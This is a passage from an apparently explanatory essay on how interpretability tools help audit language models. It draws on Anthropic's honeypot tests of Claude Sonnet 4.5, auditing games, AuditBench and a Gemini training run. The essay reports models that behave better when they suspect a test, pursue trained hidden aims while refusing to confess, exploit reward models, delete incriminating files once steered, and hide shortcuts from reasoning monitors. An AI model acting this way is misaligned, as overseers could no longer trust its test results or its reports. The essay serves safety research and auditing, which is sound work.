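Neither success required a full account of how the model works. With PISCES, the researchers needed to know which directions in the weights represented a concept. In the language case, people learned from the model's internals which part of the training recipe to inspect, and they could then correct the recipe by ordinary means. That fits Lillicrap and Kording's view that the recipe is what people can best understand and change, but here people had to examine the finished network to find the fault in the recipe.

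### What successful control says about understanding

Being able to control a model's behaviour does not prove that one understands the mechanism. Researchers who can steer a model with a direction they call "honesty" may conclude that the model represents honesty there, but the direction could be changing the behaviour for another reason. Similarly, someone who cools a heated room by placing a lamp next to the thermostat could wrongly conclude that lamps cool rooms. The lamp actually warms the thermostat, which then turns the heating down, so the trick will stop working if the thermostat is moved to another wall.

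Erramilli makes the same argument about language models. His example is a direction that correlates with entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next token. Pushing along this direction may change the model's answers in a useful way even if the direction doesn't represent the belief the researcher has in mind. He thinks a claim about what a direction represents needs independent support, such as a small network compiled from a known program, an exact calculation of what the model should believe, or an interchange intervention.

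His experiment with two hidden processes shows that a more accurate account does not always give better control. A probe trained on the model's activations sometimes gave slightly better control than the exact belief, even though the exact belief better describes what the sequence implies. The controller has to change the model's own state, which differs a little from the exact belief, and the probe was fitted to that state.

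Control is still evidence of understanding, and Bayes' rule shows how much:

new odds = old odds × *P*(success if the explanation is true) / *P*(success if it is false)

Suppose steering succeeds 90% of the time when the explanation behind it is true. If it also succeeds 60% of the time when the explanation is false, a success multiplies the odds that the explanation is true by only 1.5. If it succeeds 10% of the time when the explanation is false, a success multiplies those odds by 9.

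Two experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues differ in how easily steering could have worked even if the explanation behind it was false. In the first, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet about a carrot and a starving rabbit. The tool's description of the activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made similar replacements throughout the description. They then converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The steering worked about half of the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. Since the new description contained the word "mouse", steering might simply have made that word more likely, whether or not the model had been planning a rhyme.

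In the second experiment, the user asked for a random odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the resulting difference at a single token. This made odd numbers more common than a random push did, and every reply was still a number. Merely promoting the word "penalty" would not be expected to turn even numbers into odd ones, so this supports the idea that the model was acting on a belief about what would earn a reward, at least for this prompt. The researchers describe the model's behaviour on this prompt as brittle.

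## Whether looking inside finds problems that behaviour tests miss

In the odd-number experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 kept choosing the numbers that its instructions rewarded and never mentioned the reward. Anyone who read only its replies would have had to guess the reason. The reason matters in safety testing. A model may turn down a chance to commit fraud only because it has noticed that it is being tested, and testers would then learn little from its refusal about what it would do outside a test.

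### When a model recognises a test

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see it misbehave only 0.5% of the time. More generally,

measured rate = *a* · *t* + (1 − *a*) · *r*

where *a* is the share of tests that the model recognises, *t* is how often it misbehaves when it thinks it is in a test, and *r* is how often it misbehaves when it thinks the situation is real. Running ten times as many tests would give a more precise estimate of the 0.5%, but testers would be no closer to the 5%. They could discard every run in which the model writes that it suspects a test, but this works only if the model always writes down its suspicions.

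Developers already face this problem. Anthropic called Claude Sonnet 4.5 its "most aligned" model yet, but Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, couldn't rule out that awareness of the tests partly explained the model's low rates of deception. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of tests that tempt a model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. According to an extract from the system card on Simon Willison's blog, the model had often said that these scenarios were tests. Anthropic expected that it recognised them even when it didn't say so, because they were variations on three stories.

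Anthropic's system card for the later Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Its internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, although Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

### Suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests

Before releasing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers examined its activations as well as its behaviour. Partway through the later stages of the model's training, they trained a sparse autoencoder and used it to look for features that became more active between an early version of the model and the final one. On tests of misalignment, several of the features whose activity increased most were about fakery, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text". In one set of tests, the researchers measured the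 features only on the prompts, so the increase couldn't come from the model's own remarks about testing.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at recognising tests when asked to, compared with earlier models. According to Anthropic's system card, the researchers therefore think that the model probably had this ability early on, and that training made the recognition more prominent.

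Their main experiment used 100 invented scenarios, called honeypots, that each give the model a chance to do something wrong for its own benefit. In one, the model plays an AI assistant that has been passing a company's techniques to students. A compliance scan is about to uncover this, but during a maintenance window the assistant could delete the files without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in over 80% of the honeypots that it might be in a test, and it misbehaved in none of them.

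The researchers then steered the model away from 14 directions in its activations, one at a time. Ten were sparse autoencoder features. The other four were differences between activations on contrasting texts, such as the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" minus those for "The following is a real scenario". Suppressing any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often, and suppressing some of them also brought back misbehaviour. The highest rate of misbehaviour was 8–9%, and most directions produced rates of 1–5% or zero. In the scenario about the students, the steered model deleted the files.

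| Test | How often Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misbehaviour without steering | Misbehaviour with awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 opportunities to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Opportunities for financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features with the same strength and saw no misbehaviour. So the result is probably not just an effect of disturbing the model that strongly.

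Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested explains some of its good results, but not all of them. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots, so suppressing this awareness could undo most of the improvement there. On research sabotage, Sonnet 4 misbehaved over 40% of the time, and suppressing the awareness undid very little of Sonnet 4.5's improvement.

The 8% is closer to a worst case than an average, though people often quote it as the model's true rate of misbehaviour. It is the highest of 14 results, and the researchers had adjusted the strength of the steering by trial and error to get the largest effect that left the replies coherent. But suppressing one direction may leave some awareness in place, so a model with no suspicion at all could misbehave more often. The experiment did show that a score of zero on the honeypots was too good to take at face value,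 which nobody could have learned from the score alone.

### What the researchers did and didn't understand

Anthropic's researchers doubt that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to fool them. Among the features that changed during training, they found none related to deception or secrecy, though they call these experiments far from conclusive. When they suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, it mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, and didn't pursue harmful aims of its own. The researchers suspect that recognising a test makes the model pay more attention to its ethical principles.

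The results have other possible explanations. A direction might combine awareness of tests with something like ethical caution. In that case, the researchers would have measured how a less cautious model behaves, rather than one that doesn't suspect a test. They think this is unlikely because the contrasting texts don't mention right or wrong, but they can't rule it out. The steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. The model deleted the files without any written deliberation, which is unusual for misbehaviour in these scenarios. The random features make general damage less likely, but this particular direction could still have impaired the model's reasoning.

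It is also unclear whether the model behaves better when it silently recognises a test, or only when it writes that it is in one. In the scenario about the students, the unsteered model refused without mentioning a test, and steering still changed what it did. This suggests that silent recognition affects behaviour, but it is only one example.

The researchers found further signs of silent recognition by comparing the final model with an earlier one. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. The researchers exaggerated whatever had changed:

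amplified score = final score + α · (final score − earlier score)

With α = 1, a word with a probability of 1% in the earlier model and 2% in the final one gets about 4%, before the program rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. The amplified model identified honeypots as tests more often and sooner, including one that Sonnet 4.5 had not identified as a test. So the final model already leaned towards suspicion in cases where it didn't mention any. This method needs both models' output scores but none of their activations, so some hidden tendencies can be detected without looking very far inside a model.

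### A game with a hidden aim

Nobody knows every fault in a real model, so Anthropic's researchers couldn't check what they had missed in Sonnet 4.5. In an auditing game, one team trains a fault into a model and other teams try to find it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes one that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Developers often train chatbots to get high scores from a reward model, a network that imitates human judgements of quality. Marks and colleagues made up 52 mistakes, such as preferring recipes with chocolate in them, even for an omelette. They taught Haiku that reward models make all 52 and trained it to exploit 47. It also exploited the other five, so it had picked up a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it never to admit this.

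Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. They had to explain one of its odd behaviours and list the others with the same cause. Three teams succeeded. They found the few training documents that described the mistakes, and could then read the list or ask the model for it. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes. The team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the sparse autoencoder features that became active, and found one that was also active on the incriminating documents. But Marks and colleagues found the documents just as easily by searching the training data for texts similar in meaning to the same sentence, so the auditors may only have found a complicated way to search.

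The autoencoder did better when the auditors started from the chocolate omelette. Searching the data for similar texts found only recipes. But some features active while the model wrote the recipe concerned mistakes in reward models, and the researchers showed that turning these features on and off affected whether the model added chocolate. This is stronger evidence for looking inside than the 90-minute success, because the simpler method failed and the researchers tested whether the features influenced the behaviour. Even so, Anthropic concluded that the work didn't show whether interpretability helps with audits in practice.

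Some tricks that needed no access to activations also worked. When auditors wrote the start of a private note for the model, ending in "I should remember not to mention", it sometimes went on to mention reward models. When the researchers made it write both sides of a conversation, it wrote a user question that was directly relevant to the underlying problem.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers at Anthropic therefore built an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent won 13% of the time, and often lost because it became fixed on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

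If ten agents each had an independent 13% chance, at least one would find the answer about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to pick the right report out of ten. The researchers found that interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to winning. They had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on a new fault.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

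In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the single game with 56 models. They trained four models to have each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation and being secretly loyal to a country. They used either example conversations or invented documents, followed by one of two kinds of training against confessing. Before the training against confessing, the models trained on documents confessed about half the time when asked. After the more effective kind, they confessed about 2% of the time.

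An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. Each time, it could name up to ten suspected behaviours, and it succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded about 37% of the time. It did best with tools that had another model write varied prompts, ran them all and returned the answers. Two of these tools raised the success rate above 50%.

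One of the two tools makes the model write the user's part of the conversation. It helped to expose a model that gives Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treats everyone else normally. An investigator who never claimed to work at Anthropic would have seen nothing odd. But the model had learned from conversations with these researchers, so the user messages it wrote included lines like "I am a researcher from Anthropic". The agent sent these back to the model, which responded with praise.

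White-box tools helped mainly with the models that were easier to audit. The best was the activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Among models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, it beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. For the model that opposes AI regulation, it raised the success rate from 0% to 88%. Sparse autoencoders helped less often. For one version of that model, though, the active features they listed included "AI governance and oversight" and "regulatory frameworks", even though the prompts were generic, and this led the agent to ask about regulation.

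These results don't mean that chatting with a model is generally a better way to find faults. A planted behaviour has to show up in the model's answers, or the researchers couldn't have confirmed that it was there. The models had learned not to confess. A model that had also learned to behave well whenever someone might be testing it would be much harder to catch with black-box tools, though its activations might still reveal the fault.

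The scoring is also generous. An agent that gets one of ten suspicions right has still raised nine false alarms, which would take a real developer a lot of time to check. And since every model has a planted behaviour, the success rate doesn't show how often the agent would find fault with a sound model.

### Having the evidence and missing it

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They ran each tool on a model and asked a language model whether the output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often did not make the agent more successful.

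Sometimes the agent tried a good tool only five or ten times, too few to cover a model's possible behaviours, and then went back to chatting. Some tools also produced misleading evidence. For example, when researchers steered a model to be more honest, it sometimes appeared to have faults it didn't have, and the agent investigated those. Long lists of features were also hard to use, because the agent had to decide which ones mattered without knowing what it was looking for. Even when the agent saw the hidden behaviour, it sometimes dismissed it as an ordinary quirk.

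This weakens Gao's comparison with a debugger. A programmer often spots a wrong assumption as soon as she inspects a program's state, because she knows what the values should be, but an auditor doesn't know this for a model. The result also means that a probe's accuracy on labelled examples is a poor guide to its usefulness in an investigation, where nobody has said which property to look for. Human experts might use the same tools better than this agent did, but AuditBench didn't test them.

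### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder is meant to spare the auditor some of this work by describing activations in ordinary sentences. Anthropic's researchers build one from three copies of a language model:

1. The target model reads a text and does not change during training. The researchers record an activation *h* from it.
2. The verbaliser receives *h* and writes a description, *V*(*h*).
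3. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Its attempt is *R*(*V*(*h*)).
4. Training rewards the verbaliser and the reconstructor for making *R*(*V*(*h*)) as similar to *h* as possible.

At first the descriptions are uninformative and the reconstructions are very inaccurate, but both improve with training. The training does not require people to supply correct descriptions, which nobody has.

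The researchers tried the tool on a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku from the earlier auditing game. None of the auditors could see the training data that had given the model its hidden aim. Auditors with the tool found the aim 12–15% of the time. Those without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In the original game, the team without the data failed, so this is progress on the harder version of the problem. But most attempts still failed, and the figures come from the company that developed the tool.

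Anthropic also used the tool to look for awareness of being tested that didn't appear in the model's output. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, 16% of the tool's descriptions indicated such unstated awareness. The tool indicated awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% in real conversations.

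The low figure for real conversations shows that the tool doesn't find suspicion everywhere. But the verbaliser is a copy of a model that can itself recognise tests, so it might detect from an activation that the text looks artificial and report a suspicion that played no part in the target's behaviour. To find out whether a suspicion affects the target's behaviour, researchers have to change the suspicion and see whether the behaviour changes too, as they did with Sonnet 4.5.

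### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

Training measures only how accurately the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from the verbaliser's description, and a false description can still allow an accurate reconstruction. Suppose a verbaliser and reconstructor work perfectly, and we then change the verbaliser to swap the words "honest" and "deceptive" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor to swap them back before it reads the description. Every reconstruction is exactly as good as before, but every description that uses either word is now false.

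Such a neat swap is unlikely, because both networks start as copies of a language model that already uses words in their normal senses. Smaller errors are more plausible. The verbaliser might add a false detail that the reconstructor has learned to ignore, which would not raise the training loss. The verbaliser might also do well by describing the target's input text. The reconstructor, as a copy of the same model, could work out much of the activation from that description, and the auditor would learn little about the target's reasoning.

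The tool's descriptions sometimes include false details. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. Auditors can catch an error like this by checking the text, but they can't check a described motive that way. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods. The computation required also limits the tool's use. It writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take millions.

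### When training removes the evidence

The easiest way to look for a model's motive is to read its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google made this evidence less reliable in one training run, when a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning.

Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

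Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would have thought the problem was mostly solved. A commenter on Gao's post had worried that training against a probe would have the same effect. The Google result gives developers a reason to keep some detectors out of training, so they still have an independent check at the end.

### How much a clean audit is worth

An auditor who finds a hidden aim, and confirms it by changing the model's activations or its training data, has shown that the fault is there. An auditor who finds nothing has learned something too, but how much depends on how likely the audit was to find a fault. If *d* is the chance that the audit would detect a fault, and the auditor never accuses a sound model, then after a clean result

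new odds of a fault = old odds × (1 − *d*)

Suppose developers start out thinking that there is a 10% chance of a serious hidden fault.

| Chance of detecting the fault | Probability of a fault after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 13%, like a single agent in the auditing game | 8.8% |
| 37%, like the AuditBench agent with ordinary chat | 6.5% |
| 50%, a little below the best AuditBench tools | 5.3% |
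| 90% | 1.1% |

Given the detection rates in these experiments, an audit that finds no faults is only weak evidence that there are none. Those rates are also for faults that researchers planted, and nobody knows how well they carry over to faults that arise on their own.

Several audits can support a stronger conclusion if they have different weaknesses. A model that recognises when it is being tested could pass every behaviour test for that reason, so adding another might not lower the chance that a fault goes undetected. An internal tool that caught only 15% of the faults that behaviour tests miss would lower that chance by 15%. This is a better argument for white-box methods than their average scores on AuditBench, and it holds even if chatting with the model is better at finding most faults.

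Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines four lines of evidence to argue that severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the particular training the models received, and an assessment of their alignment. Each line alone supports only a weaker claim, that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

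The evaluation organisation METR (2026) had already raised this concern in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) complains more broadly that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

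In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

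Jurkovic and colleagues' reason for thinking the risk is low will become weaker as models become more capable. Developers will then need audits that are much more likely to find a fault if there is one, and they can measure that likelihood only by planting faults that resemble the ones they fear.
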